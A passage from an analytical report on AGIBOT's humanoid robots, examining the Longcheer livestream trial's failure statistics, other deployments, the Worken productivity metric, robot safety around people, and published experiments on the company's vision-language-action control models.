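The date of the fault is unclear. ITBear puts it on the afternoon of 23 June, but AGIBOT's log from that evening shows no failures that day. If the company was counting tablets, the reported dip to 99.96% means either two failures in about 5,000 tablets, a total the line reached on the afternoon of 24 June, or one failure in about 2,500, which it reached on the afternoon of 23 June. In the first case, AGIBOT counted both stacked tablets and ITBear has the wrong day. In the second, AGIBOT counted one failure and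 left it out of the first day's log.

Two failures fit the later figures better than one. Two would give the published 99.98% at 12,216 tablets and 99.99% at 17,625, while one would round to 99.99% at both points. The fault therefore probably happened on the second day, as logged.

All of this assumes that AGIBOT calculated its rate per tablet, but its closing release calls the figure a "task success rate" and reports 64,828 tasks. If the rate was calculated per task, the published percentages imply seven to nine failures, but the press described only one incident. Ziniu News makes the unit less clear by calling the 17,625 tablets "operations".

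It's also unclear what counts as a failure. A robot that lifts out a badly seated tablet and tries again probably succeeds by AGIBOT's definition, though it loses time. April's eight-hour run had the same problem. CnTechPost reported zero errors, but The Financial Daily reported a success rate of "above 99.5 percent" with no *major* failure. A rate of 99.5% would allow 11 failures in 2,283 tasks.

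### How often the robots might fail

If two of the 17,625 tablets failed, and each tablet had the same independent chance of failing, the best estimate of the failure rate is about one in 8,800. But with only two failures, luck could have made the robots look much better or worse than they are.

The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from one in 73,000 to one in 2,440. If the true rate were one in 2,440, the robots would have had only a 2.5% chance of finishing the trial with two failures or fewer. If it were one in 73,000, they would have had only a 2.5% chance of two or more. The result is therefore compatible with success rates from 99.96% to 99.999%. At the trial's pace, the robots would fail almost every day at the lower success rate and once every 25 days at the higher one.

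The same fault stacked both tablets, so the assumption of independence is doubtful, and it may be better to count one incident in six days. That widens the interval further, from nearly one incident a day to one every eight months. Ai told ITBear that AGIBOT was aiming for one fault a month. If that means one per robot, a single fault among eight robots in six days is good enough. If it means one for the whole line, the trial was too short to show whether the line met the target.

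If the results count tasks, eight failures in 64,828 would still be a success rate of 99.99%, but would mean an interruption every 2,200 tablets, four times as often as if only two tablets had failed. For a factory manager, whether the results count tasks or tablets is probably the most important ambiguity in them.

AGIBOT and Longcheer could settle most of this with data they presumably already have. By the end of June the robots had worked on the main line for over three months. Even at half of June's output, they would have handled about 150,000 tablets. A log of every stoppage over that period, including the weeks when things went badly, would give a far more precise failure rate than six days on camera.

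### Strengths and weaknesses of the trial

AGIBOT deserves some credit for how it ran the trial. The robots had to keep up with a customer's line and work with machines that AGIBOT hadn't designed. AGIBOT (2026) announced the dates on 5 June, more than two weeks ahead, so it couldn't run the robots privately and publish only a good week. Ziniu News counted 20.45 million views, and reporters were in the building, so AGIBOT would have had trouble hiding a long breakdown.

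Viewers couldn't see whether engineers were adjusting the software or how many were standing by. Ziniu News wrote that the robots needed no *continuous* human intervention, which doesn't rule out occasional help. AGIBOT published totals but not a log of each stoppage and intervention, and no independent observer published a count covering the whole stream.

Securities Times reported AGIBOT's statement that the broadcast was unedited and unrehearsed. "Unrehearsed" is a stretch, since the robots had already spent three months on the same line. Yao argued that the livestream just showed the work the robots had done daily since March. That makes the results more representative of this line but less informative about how they would perform on a new one.

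The task was also narrow. Tablets are flat, rigid and similar in shape, and they arrive on a conveyor. Factories have long used robot arms for this kind of job, and Longcheer already uses them widely to test phones and tablets. To be worth using, the G2 has to do something an arm can't, or do the same job more cheaply.

Zhang Long's answer was flexibility. He described the G2 as a self-driving cart, a robot arm and a brain combined. Engineers can train a new skill away from the line and send it to every robot over the cloud. When orders change, the factory can move the robots to other jobs, which it can't do with an arm bolted to the floor. Robots would do most of the work when orders are low, and people would join them at peaks.

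It's a plausible argument, but six days of the same tests provided little evidence either way. AGIBOT's closing release doesn't mention a change of tablet model or a robot moving to a different kind of work. The best demonstration of flexibility came by accident, when the robot with the broken connection went to help at another station.

Zhu also asked whether an arm on a mobile base would be cheaper. Ai replied that a human-like body is better for collecting training data. That gives AGIBOT a reason to build humanoids, but it doesn't obviously justify Longcheer buying them. Neither company published the cost of the robots, maintenance or support engineers.

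The mistaken "24/7" matters because the number of shifts affects how quickly a robot pays for itself. If a robot costs 400,000 yuan and replaces one worker per shift, each costing 80,000 yuan a year, it pays for itself in five years on one shift or two and a half on two, before any spending on support. The trial covered one long shift a day, so it offers no evidence about a second.

### Li Long's view of what remains unsolved

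Li was happy with the result and told Shangguan News that he would have been satisfied with 99.9%. He hoped that every remaining problem would come up during the livestream, since each one brought the robots closer to real use. His comments suggest that Longcheer still regarded the line as partly an experiment.

His main concern was reliability at the workers' pace. The robots sit in the middle of a line with dozens of people before and after them, and if the robots stop, all those people wait. With 40 people on the line, a two-minute stoppage would waste 80 minutes of labour. A robot here needs to be more reliable than one working alone, and a low price can't make up for frequent stops.

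The other unsolved problem was that engineers had to train the AI for each new job. Yao said that after the first workstation, copying the set-up to others took one to two weeks each. Going from one test in mid-March to four in May is only a little slower than that. But those tests all involve putting the same tablet into a machine, so they are weak evidence of how long an unfamiliar job would take.

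Longcheer's next job for the robots gives a better idea of their value. In June AGIBOT planned to start some precision assembly in the third quarter. On 27 November it announced that G2s at Longcheer were fitting speaker modules on the production line, IT Home reported, and that the same robot could do both loading and assembly without modification. Assembly is harder than loading, and a customer that gives its robots more work five months after a filmed trial must see some value in them. But the announcement came about two months after the planned quarter ended, and it didn't include output, an error rate or the number of robots, although in April AGIBOT had planned to have 100 deployed by the end of September.

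## What reports from other workplaces show

AGIBOT has named many customers besides Longcheer, but their results are much harder to check. Most reports give a place and a task, some give the number of robots, and hardly any give an error rate. The reports still matter because eight robots on one tablet line don't show where thousands of others have gone.

### Other factories

In March 2026, AGIBOT's robots started work at a battery plant of SAIC-GM, the joint venture between the Chinese carmaker SAIC and General Motors. Ye reports that they position parts to within 0.1 mm on the battery line for a Buick model and take about two seconds per piece. The article doesn't give the robots' model, number, hours or error rate.

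Two seconds is very fast for this kind of robot. A G2 at Longcheer needed about 20 seconds to handle one tablet. At that speed, a single robot would have to pick up ten battery cells at a time to average two seconds each, though several robots may share the work. The 0.1 mm figure matches the repeatability in the G2's manual, so it may be the arm's specification rather than a measurement from the plant. Like Longcheer, SAIC owns part of AGIBOT.

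Groups of G2s also work on production lines at the car-parts maker Joyson Electronics, according to Yang's report on Counterpoint's research, which doesn't include the number of robots or any results. AGIBOT's robots have worked in factories since at least July 2025, when a wheeled A2-W started at a plant owned by another parts maker, Fulin Precision. Yicai Global's *AgiBot Robot Starts at Fulin Precision Plant* reported that the robot might replace two workers. A newly founded company, Anu Intelligent, handled the integration, so using the robot cost more than its price.

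The factory case that AGIBOT presented in July 2026 is the Longcheer line again. AGIBOT reported 36 hours of integration, about 3,000 units a shift, over 64 hours of operation and downtime losses below 4%. An April release carried by the news agency AAP had already given the same figures, except that it put the hours of operation at over 140.

### The Chimelong theme park

AGIBOT's largest known deployment is at an indoor theme park in Hengqin, next to Macau. The operator, Chimelong, bought the robots and signed a ten-year partnership, as Shen Siqi reported in *智元2万台下线后，场景开始“造”机器人* for Wallstreetcn. More than 300 robots, some of them robot dogs, started work there on 24 September 2026. They play rock-paper-scissors and table tennis with visitors, write calligraphy, perform tea ceremonies and explain marine life.

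The most useful independent observation is in *超300台机器人“上岗”长隆* (Wen, 2026). Wen visited on opening day for the *National Business Daily* and saw an employee beside each robot, there to control it or to help visitors use it. Xiong Yan, a co-president of AGIBOT, told reporters the same day that there was about one person for every three robots. Xiong may have left out attendants who only help visitors.

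A month later, Hu (2026) reported in *给机器人算“绩效”*, for Yicai, that the park had started with one attendant per robot and moved to one for every three. AGIBOT wants one for every ten by the end of the year and, eventually, one for every 20. Peng Zhihui told reporters that customers will never buy robots on a large scale if each one needs a "nanny".

The robots' reliability in conversation is also unclear. Wang Chuang, the senior vice president, gave the example of a robot that talks to 1,000 visitors in a day and fails with 100 of them. He was illustrating how AGIBOT finds problems to fix, but he evidently didn't think a 10% failure rate would sound absurd. Wang also put the A3 series' battery life at ten hours, while AGIBOT's July release lists up to eight for the A3 Ultra.

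Wang said visitors preferred simple games to the technically difficult acts. AGIBOT tracks how many people use each robot and plans to replace acts that lose their audience. The robots have reportedly brought in more visitors, but Hu gives no figures. The park also opened a week before China's National Day holiday, when theme parks fill up anyway.

Deng Taihua said at the opening that Chimelong would have 1,000 robots by the end of 2026, which for now is only the seller's forecast. If Chimelong pays for another 700 after seeing what the first 300 cost and earn, that will be much better evidence of demand than the original order. Chimelong's vice president, Jiang Minling, said the park had chosen an indoor site because the robots still work poorly outdoors, especially in rain.

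### Metro stations, a hospital and hotels

Ziniu News reported in November that 120 G2s in the Guangzhou Metro direct passengers through security checks and answer their questions. That is 15 times as many as worked in the Longcheer trial. AGIBOT promotes the G2 mainly for factory work, but the largest known group of them serves metro passengers, so G-series output is a poor guide to how many robots work in factories.

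At Peking University People's Hospital, an X2 gives directions and accompanies patients to departments. One robot there worked autonomously for 170 hours in October, about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a month. A3 Ultras greet guests and deliver items in hotels, and Gasgoo names the Shangri-La chain as a test site. Robots also guide tourists around the Kuanzhai Alleys, an old quarter of Chengdu.

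| Workplace | Task | Robots | Period | Published result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIC-GM | precision work on batteries | – | since March 2026 | about 2 seconds a piece | Ye |
| Joyson Electronics | making car parts | "groups" of G2s | – | – | Yang |
| Chimelong | games, shows, guiding | over 300 | since 24 September 2026 | 33,480 Worken | Hu |
| Guangzhou Metro | guiding passengers | 120 G2s | – | – | Ziniu News |
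| People's Hospital | giving directions | X2 | October 2026 | 170 hours by one robot | Ziniu News |
| Shangri-La | hotel services | – | – | – | Gasgoo |

Apart from what Wen saw at Chimelong, nearly all of this probably comes from AGIBOT.

### Measuring work with Worken

The Chimelong result in the table uses Worken, the unit that AGIBOT introduced on 29 October. AGIBOT (2026) calls it "a proposed framework" for measuring robots' productive work. Hu gives the formula:

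Worken = active robots × autonomous hours × output ratio

The output ratio compares a robot's output with a benchmark, such as an average person's output (Koetsier, 2026, *World’s Biggest Humanoid Robot Maker Wants To Change How We Measure Robot Work*). With an average person as the benchmark, one Worken is roughly an hour of human work.

Suppose a warehouse buys ten robots and leaves two in storage. The other eight are switched on for ten hours a day, but for two of those hours an operator controls them or an engineer resets them. Each robot packs 40 boxes an hour and a person packs 50, so the output ratio is 0.8. The day's total excludes the stored robots and the two lost hours, so it is 8 robots × 8 hours × 0.8 = 51.2 Worken. If engineers halve the lost time, the total rises to 57.6.

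The shipment count is ten in both cases, and would be ten even if all the robots stayed in storage. Properly measured hours of useful work are closer to what a customer pays for.

AGIBOT's own figures suggest that its robots do little work so far. Its total for Chimelong is 33,480 Worken for 300 robots. Hu doesn't give the period, but the park had been open for 36 days when AGIBOT presented the number. That works out to 3.1 Worken per robot per day over the 36 days, or 3.6 if the total covers all of October. Both averages are exact to one decimal place, so AGIBOT may have multiplied round averages instead of adding up each robot's log. A robot on duty for ten hours a day would reach either average with an output ratio of only about a third.

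The formula also leaves out the attendants. At one person for three robots, 300 robots need 100 people. If each works eight hours, they put in 800 hours a day to support robots that produce 930 to 1,080 Worken. With one attendant per robot, as on opening day, people would put in 2,400 hours, more than twice what the robots produce. These figures slightly overstate the support the robots need, because some attendants help visitors in ways that any attraction would require. At one person for ten robots, the attendants' time would fall to 240 hours, and the arrangement would start to look like it saves labor.

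Ziniu News reports that AGIBOT's regular deployments total over 62,000 Worken, based on October's operations. If that is one month's output, it equals the work of about 365 full-time employees. AGIBOT had built more than 20,000 robots by then. The total presumably omits many robots in laboratories, rental fleets and factories that AGIBOT doesn't track, but it is the amount of regular work that AGIBOT itself was willing to claim. More than half of it came from one theme park.

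Factory work was probably a small part of the total. LeiTech reported from a July exhibition that AGIBOT puts the Longcheer robots at 80–90% of human efficiency. At that efficiency, eight robots working 64 hours produce 410 to 460 Worken. At the same pace, they would produce at most 2,000 in a 26-day month, or 3% of the total, though Longcheer may have had more than eight robots by October.

It's also doubtful whether AGIBOT can add these numbers together. For tablets, the output ratio is simple because a person and a robot can do the same job and someone can count the results, but rock-paper-scissors has no obvious unit of output. O'Shei (2026), in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*, expects the human benchmark to be the contentious part of the formula, since the ratio depends on how narrowly one defines the task. People adjust to a box lying the wrong way round,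 and a benchmark that leaves out such cases favours the robot.

People already use the ratio loosely, as the hospital figure shows. AGIBOT converted the X2's 170 hours into 153 Worken, a ratio of 0.9. Ziniu News explains this as 170 hours on duty and 153 hours of real work, which makes the ratio a share of the robot's time rather than a comparison with a person. A robot could spend 90% of its shift answering questions and still help only half as many patients as a receptionist.

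To check a Worken figure, an outside auditor would need logs of when each robot started, stopped and was handed over to an operator. O'Shei warns that time switched on often includes interventions, resets and pauses for overheating. The auditor would also need a rule for what counts as an intervention, such as whether to include a single click by a remote operator. The customer would be best placed to measure the human benchmark, using people doing the same job at the same site, and to decide which work was good enough to count. The result should appear alongside the hours worked by attendants and engineers.

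None of this is in place yet. Hu reports that AGIBOT calculates Worken internally and has applied to register the name as a trademark. A lawyer said the trademark could stop other companies from using the name, which would be awkward for a unit intended for the whole industry. Wang's idea of eventually charging customers by the Worken is more promising, because customers who pay for each hour have a good reason to check how the hours are counted.

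### Results from other makers

Other makers' results have similar gaps. Huxiu's *一台人形机器人，到底要工作多久才能回本？* (2026) found that no humanoid project had published its price, working hours, human interventions and savings together.

The American company Figure AI has published some of the more substantial totals. Its robots worked for over 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, an average of about one every 50 seconds. The eight robots in the Longcheer livestream worked about 512 robot-hours, so Figure has the longer record, but AGIBOT let the public watch. Figure hasn't published how often people stepped in at BMW.

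VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* reports that UBTECH considers its Walker robots about half as productive as people and aims to reach 80% by 2027. Workers also have to change the robots' hands between tasks. UBTECH has no reason to understate its robots' productivity, so its estimate is more credible than most claims in the industry. AGIBOT's figure of 80–90% at Longcheer already meets UBTECH's target, but it covers one narrow job that engineers spent months preparing.

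Robotera, a Chinese robot maker, has a clearer record of improvement. Its robots handled about 100 items an hour when they started at a logistics centre. After six months of adjustment they reached 1,200, the pace of a skilled worker. Huxiu points out that nobody has published the cost of the engineers' time over those six months.

Galbot announced in March 2026 that its robots had passed acceptance on a production line at the battery maker CATL, Yang reports. Acceptance normally means the customer has agreed that the equipment meets the contract, which is a stronger test than a demonstration. But Yang doesn't give the acceptance criteria, the speed or the number of robots.

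| Maker and workplace | Speed | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| AGIBOT at Longcheer | 80–90% of a person's | no full log of interventions |
| Figure at BMW | about 72 parts an hour | not published |
| UBTECH, Walker robots | about 50% of a person's | workers change the hands |
| Robotera, logistics centre | 1,200 items an hour | six months of adjustment |
| Galbot at CATL | not published | not published |

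The speeds aren't directly comparable, because a sheet-metal part, a parcel and a tablet take different amounts of handling. The makers supplied most of the figures. The public trial at Longcheer compares well with the other reports in terms of independence.

Agility Robotics, an American maker preparing to list on the stock market, has published the most detailed costs. Its Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites. According to Huxiu, each robot costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility calculates that a customer recovers the $200,000 in about 1.1 years if the robot works 120 hours a week and replaces labour that costs $30.50 an hour.

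The result depends heavily on those assumptions. At constant wages, the robot would replace about $190,000 of labour a year. Including deployment and maintenance lengthens the payback period to 1.4 years. If the robot works at half a person's speed, as UBTECH's do, the period is 3.7 years. If it also needs a third of an attendant's time, as at Chimelong, the attendant and maintenance cost slightly more than the labour it replaces, and the robot never pays for itself. A customer may not face all of these conditions, but they show why speed and supervision matter more than the purchase price alone.

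Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for robots of all kinds. It estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. China's robots are often cheaper, but wages there are also lower.

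### Safety around people

At Chimelong, the robots work among crowds that include small children. Hu reports that children sometimes hug the robots, which AGIBOT hadn't anticipated. A theme park can't train its visitors to keep clear of a moving arm the way a factory can train its workers.

AGIBOT gave the A3 sensors that cover all directions, and the arm stops if someone comes within reach while it's moving. Sensors alone aren't enough, because the robot takes time to react. If the robot's hand is moving at one metre a second and the robot needs a fifth of a second to detect a child and start braking, the hand travels 20 cm before it begins to slow down. AGIBOT therefore also makes the joints yield when they meet resistance, which reduces the force of a collision.

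Wen and Shen Siqi describe these precautions, but neither gives a count of collisions, injuries or emergency stops at the park. The robots at Longcheer bumped into each other during preparation, even in a controlled space with a fixed task.

AGIBOT's main products have certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety, according to *Guangzhou Daily*'s *长隆携手智元* (2026). Functional safety means that protections such as an emergency stop work reliably, even when a component fails. The article is promotional and doesn't name the certifying bodies or the standards, which vary by setting. ISO, the international standards organisation, has separate safety standards for industrial robots (ISO 10218) and personal care robots (ISO 13482), so a certificate for use among trained factory workers wouldn't show that a robot is safe to hug.

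The attendants are also a safety measure. Wang said AGIBOT assigns people to watch the robots when a project starts, then makes improvements based on operating data. With each step towards one attendant for ten robots, safety depends more on the sensors and joints. Charging by the Worken could add to the pressure on safety, because a robot that stops whenever a child comes close produces less billable work.

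## What published experiments show about the control models

How many attendants a robot needs depends largely on the neural network that controls its movements. For handling objects, that network is often a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements. AGIBOT's researchers have published experiments on these and related models since March 2025, mostly using the G1. Their papers include failure rates, which the company's press releases usually leave out.

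### How a vision-language-action model works

Training starts with teleoperation. As the operator moves the hand controllers, software calculates the joint angles needed to put the robot's grippers in the matching positions, and the robot records images and joint positions 30 times a second. Annotators then check the recording and describe the task in words, such as "pour water into the cup". Researchers call the recording of one attempt a trajectory.

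Next, engineers pre-train a network on trajectories from many tasks. The network receives the images, the instruction and the current joint positions, and learns to output the movements that the operator made next. Engineers often start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web data to connect images with text, so it doesn't have to learn what a cup looks like from the robot recordings.

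Training the network to output the average of the recorded movements doesn't work well. If half the operators reached around the left of a bottle and half around the right, the average path runs straight into the bottle. Many models avoid this with flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random numbers into one plausible movement. Suppose an operator turned a joint to 0.2 radians and the random starting number is 0.8. A point that is a fraction *w* of the way from the random number to the recorded movement is

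(1 − *w*) × 0.8 + *w* × 0.2

The network receives this point and has to predict the direction, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. When the robot is working, the software draws a new random number and moves that number in small steps in the predicted direction. Different starting numbers can lead to the left or right route, but should rarely lead to the middle.

Engineers usually fine-tune the model afterwards by training it further on demonstrations of the one task they need. The robot can then work without an operator. The model predicts a short sequence of movements (an "action chunk"), the robot carries it out and takes new images, and the cycle repeats. AGIBOT's GO-1 model predicts about 30 movements at a time, or one second of motion. A robot that finishes each chunk before taking new images may need up to a second to react to a slipping cup.

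### AgiBot World and GO-1

*AgiBot World Colosseo* (Bu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents GO-1 and the dataset used to train it. AGIBOT built a 4,000-square-metre site with mock homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices, where operators guided more than 100 G1s through 217 tasks. They recorded 1,001,552 trajectories totalling 2,976 hours.

Those totals work out to under 11 seconds per trajectory, but the same paper reports that a typical trajectory lasts about 30 seconds. The researchers may have counted some steps of a task as separate trajectories, so hours are probably the better measure of the dataset's size. The robots averaged at most 30 hours of data each, so the supply of operators and the work of resetting scenes and checking recordings probably limited the dataset more than the number of robots did.

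GO-1 can also learn from videos of people, which show how hands move objects but contain no joint angles. Its training has three stages:

1. One network compares two video frames and compresses the change between them into four symbols. A second network has to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the symbols, which forces the symbols to capture what moved.
2. A vision-language model with two billion parameters, extended with a "latent planner", learns to predict those symbols from the current images and the instruction.
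3. An "action expert" learns to turn the predicted symbols, the images and the joint positions into movements.

The researchers tested GO-1 on five tasks, including pouring water, folding shorts and putting drinks on a shelf. Each task had 30 trials, 10 in a familiar set-up and 20 with changes such as new positions or distracting objects. They compared GO-1 with two earlier models, RDT-1B and π0, and with a version of GO-1 without the planner. According to the paper's abstract, GO-1 scored over 60% on complex tasks and beat RDT-1B by 32%. Including the planner raised the average score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

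These scores give partial credit, so a robot that lifts the kettle but misses the cup still gets some points. The share of tasks that GO-1 finished completely can't be higher than its score and may be lower. The samples are also small. Even if the robot had finished 18 of 30 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%.

The AgiBot World dataset itself helped. In familiar set-ups, RDT-1B scored 0.77 after pre-training on AgiBot World and 0.47 after pre-training on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of recordings from many laboratories. In unfamiliar set-ups, it scored 0.67 and 0.38 respectively. Part of the advantage presumably came from testing on the same kind of robot used to record AgiBot World.

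The evidence on the quantity and quality of data is weaker. Bu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between performance and the number of trajectories, but they used only three dataset sizes. With so few points, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in six. They also found that training on recordings that people had checked, rather than unchecked ones, raised the score for wiping a table by 0.18. They describe the checked set as smaller, but it was about 10% larger by their own count (528 trajectories against 482), so quantity may explain some of the gain.

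### Genie Envisioner's video predictions

AGIBOT next trained a model to predict video. In *Genie Envisioner*, Liao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a general video generator further on AgiBot World. Given an instruction and the current images, it predicts what the robot's head and wrist cameras will record next. A smaller network, GE-Act, converts the generator's internal representation into movements. It doesn't need the finished video, so it can produce 54 movements, or 1.8 seconds of motion, in a fifth of a second.

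The researchers tested GE-Act on five tasks with the G1, such as making a sandwich and packing detergent bags from a moving conveyor. GE-Act outperformed two other models, UniVLA and Nvidia's GR00T N1, after all three had trained on the same demonstrations.

A simpler experiment shows how much the robot recordings contributed. The task was to put a red cylinder into a paper cup, with both in fixed positions, and every version of the model trained on the same 305 demonstrations. The best version with AgiBot World pre-training finished the task 89% of the time, with several attempts allowed at each step, while no version without it exceeded 30%. When the researchers scored each step separately, the best pre-trained version got 76%.

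GE-Act also worked on another company's two-armed robot, the Agilex Cobot Magic, after about an hour of demonstrations for each task. It could fold boxes and cloth, while UniVLA and GR00T N1 never completed either task. After the demonstrations are recorded, the model still has to be adapted to the new task, which took two days on eight Nvidia A100 processors in the standard procedure for the G1. This retraining is a milder version of the problem that Li Long described at Longcheer.

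### Unfamiliar rooms, objects and instructions

The most informative test of AGIBOT's models was done without fine-tuning. In *GE-Act 2.0*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave G1 and G2 robots 100 tasks with objects, rooms, lighting and backgrounds that were absent from the training data. Each robot attempted each task 10 times.

GE-Act 2.0 first predicts how the scene should look in the near future. A separate network, the inverse dynamics model, works out which movements would produce that scene. This split lets researchers use more kinds of training data. The first network can learn from videos that lack joint positions, including videos of people, and the second can learn from recordings that lack instructions, including failed attempts.

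Because of the split, the predicted future may show the robot passing a bottle on the left when the operator went right, and training on that mismatch teaches the model a useless average. To avoid this, the researchers generate several futures and train on the one that best matches the recorded movement. In a small test, this raised the success rate for picking up a block from 3 in 25 attempts to 10 in 25.

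Four versions of the model shared the same earlier training on tens of thousands of hours of data but received different amounts of data in the last stage of pre-training.

| Data in last stage | G1 success rate | G2 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 hours | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 hours | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 hours | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 hours | 44.1% | 31.1% |

More data helped at every step, and each figure is based on 1,000 attempts, so chance can't explain the overall rise. But even the best version failed more often than it succeeded. The G2, which AGIBOT sells for factory work, failed in more than two-thirds of its attempts. The G2 version tested supplied less than 2% of the data, so it improved mostly because of recordings from other robots, chiefly the G1.

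Success depended heavily on the skill. Wiping had 824 hours of training data and succeeded 77% of the time on the G1, while sweeping, a similar motion, had 65 hours and succeeded 3% of the time. The robots failed all 240 attempts to operate a zip. Across skills, Liu and colleagues found that ten times as much data went with about seven times the odds of success (successes divided by failures).

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of data, because operators may record easy skills more often. In the table, 100 times as much data raised the G1's odds less than fourfold, or about twofold for each tenfold increase in data. This second estimate is too low because it averages over easy and hard tasks, but the gap between the two estimates is large.

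The G1 also struggled with unusual instructions. In 295 attempts at picking up and placing objects, it reached only the correct object or container in 83% and finished the job in 73%. With phrases like "second from the left", it chose correctly in 13% of picks and 27% of placements. Such phrases made up 0.13% of the training instructions, though a warehouse worker might hear them every day.

AGIBOT ran all of these tests itself, but its publication of a 31% success rate suggests it wasn't just trying to flatter its product. Outside tests mostly cover the models AGIBOT builds on. *ODEAction* (2026) lists results for RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark with 50 two-armed tasks. π0.5, the starting point for two of AGIBOT's experiments on learning from fleets, succeeded in 82.7% of attempts in tidy scenes and 76.8% in randomised ones. The older π0 fell from 65.9% to 58.4%, while a newer model, ABot-M0,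 lost only one percentage point. Newer models seem to be less affected by changes in a scene, at least in simulation and on tasks they have trained for.

*Genie Sim 3.0* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes AGIBOT's own simulator, which is designed for both training and testing. A language model builds scenes from written descriptions using 5,140 virtual objects, and a vision-language model judges whether the robot succeeded. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task. The scores differed by 0.04 on average and by 0.11 at most. The simulator is therefore not precise enough to distinguish a model that scores 99% from one that scores 99.99%, but it can distinguish 60% from 80% if engineers have fine-tuned both models for the task, as they had here.

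Real-world tests across several laboratories would be stronger evidence. *RoboColosseum* (2026) sets up such a test for eight AI systems on four types of robot, with the same cameras and controls at every site. None of the robots comes from AGIBOT. One is Unitree's G1, which is unrelated to AGIBOT's robot of the same name.

### Learning from the robots' own attempts

Operators' demonstrations rarely include the mistakes that a model makes. A robot that tends to grip a shirt too near the edge, for example, ends up in situations that a skilled operator never recorded. AGIBOT has therefore tried training models on data from robots working by themselves.

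*SOP* (2026) tested 10 G1s on shelf restocking, laundry folding and box assembly. A person watched and took over when a robot was about to fail. The robots uploaded their own attempts and the corrections to a central computer, which updated one shared model and sent it back, typically within seconds or tens of seconds. After three hours, success rates were between 94% and 98%.

The experiment also compared letting the robots practise with giving them more demonstrations. In a model with half the usual pre-training data, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate only from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Those three hours amounted to at most 12 robot-hours, even if four robots practised in parallel.

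The researchers then varied the number of robots on the restocking task.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Time to reach 80% | Robot time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes | 174 minutes |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes | 253 minutes |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes | 287 minutes |

*SOP* describes this as near-linear scaling, which is generous. Four robots reached 80% in 41% of the time one robot needed, but linear scaling would have cut it to 25%. They also used 65% more robot time in total, so the model learned less from each hour of robot work.

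In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced imitation with reinforcement learning so that the model could also learn from failures. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the value of each one-second chunk of movement. During practice, the critic's target for a chunk is the reward in that second plus 0.997 times the estimated value of the situation one second later. Credit for a success therefore spreads backwards, one second at a time, to the start of the task. A success three minutes away is worth 0.58. The training then shifts the control model towards movements with high estimated values.

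The researchers used 16 G1s and eight tasks, four in grocery restocking and four lasting three to five minutes, such as making tea. A single model handled all eight and scored 0.76 on average after training on demonstrations alone. Reinforcement learning on existing recordings, about a third of which were failures or deliberate exploration of mistakes, raised the score to 0.88. Four hours of practice by the fleet, or about 60 robot-hours, then raised it to 0.95.

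New data from the fleet therefore accounted for 0.07 of the 0.19 gain, and better use of old recordings accounted for the rest. The method also mattered, since imitation with human corrections reached only 0.85 with a similar amount of new data and slightly worsened performance on the tea-making task.

The average score of 0.91 on long tasks makes the robot sound more reliable than it is. The score is averaged over steps, and a step that needed a second try earns half marks. If each step had an independent 91% chance of going perfectly, the robot would complete all eight steps of a long task flawlessly only 47% of the time. The practice sessions also included human interventions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly account for safety.

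### Whether a larger fleet produces better robots

Wang and colleagues describe a "data flywheel" in which working robots produce data that improves their shared model, and the better model makes it possible to deploy more robots. If this works at scale, every robot AGIBOT sells, including the 15,000th, will improve the others as well as doing its own work.

The experiments support the idea that data from a fleet of robots can improve their control models, but they used only 4 to 16 robots. *SOP* leaves open whether the gains continue in much larger fleets. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar system for 96 robots, which is still under 1% of the number AGIBOT has built.

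Most of AGIBOT's robots also can't contribute much data about handling objects. A dancing X2 that plays programmed movements may produce useful data about balance or worn joints, but nothing about how to grip a box. The wheeled G series, designed for handling objects, made up only 29% of the first 10,000 robots. Even some of those, such as the 120 G2s in the Guangzhou Metro, mostly talk to people.

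Few of the others seem to send back usable recordings, judging by the size of the training set. AGIBOT had built 2,909 G-series robots by March 2026. A little over ten hours of usable work from each would have filled the entire 30,000-hour dataset that GE-Act 2.0 used six months later, and that dataset also included simulations and other groups' recordings. AGIBOT did use some data from deployed robots to train the inverse dynamics model, but the fleet can't have been returning much of its daily work in a form the researchers wanted. Customers may not allow recording in their factories, and recordings are harder to use without reliable labels showing whether the task succeeded.

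Variety in training data matters as much as volume. A G2 that loads tablets all year produces thousands of hours of nearly identical movements. Those recordings should help it load tablets, since a robot's own mistakes are the most useful data for the job it already does, but they probably won't help it learn to operate a zip. For new skills, the mock shops and homes in data-collection centres may be more useful than a much larger number of robots in factories.

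However, a fleet of robots doing varied work could make a big difference. The G1's odds of success in unfamiliar settings roughly doubled when the amount of data rose from 5,000 to 30,000 hours. A crude extrapolation from those two points suggests that a 90% success rate would require about 350 times as much data, or more than 10 million hours. If each robot recorded three useful hours a day, 10,000 robots could supply that much data in about a year, while a laboratory with 100 robots would need a century.

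The flywheel also depends on human operators, who had to notice and correct failures in both of AGIBOT's fleet experiments. If every ten robots need one operator, 10,000 robots would need 1,000 operators per shift. *SOP* suggests that models could learn to recognise success by themselves, which would remove some of this work.

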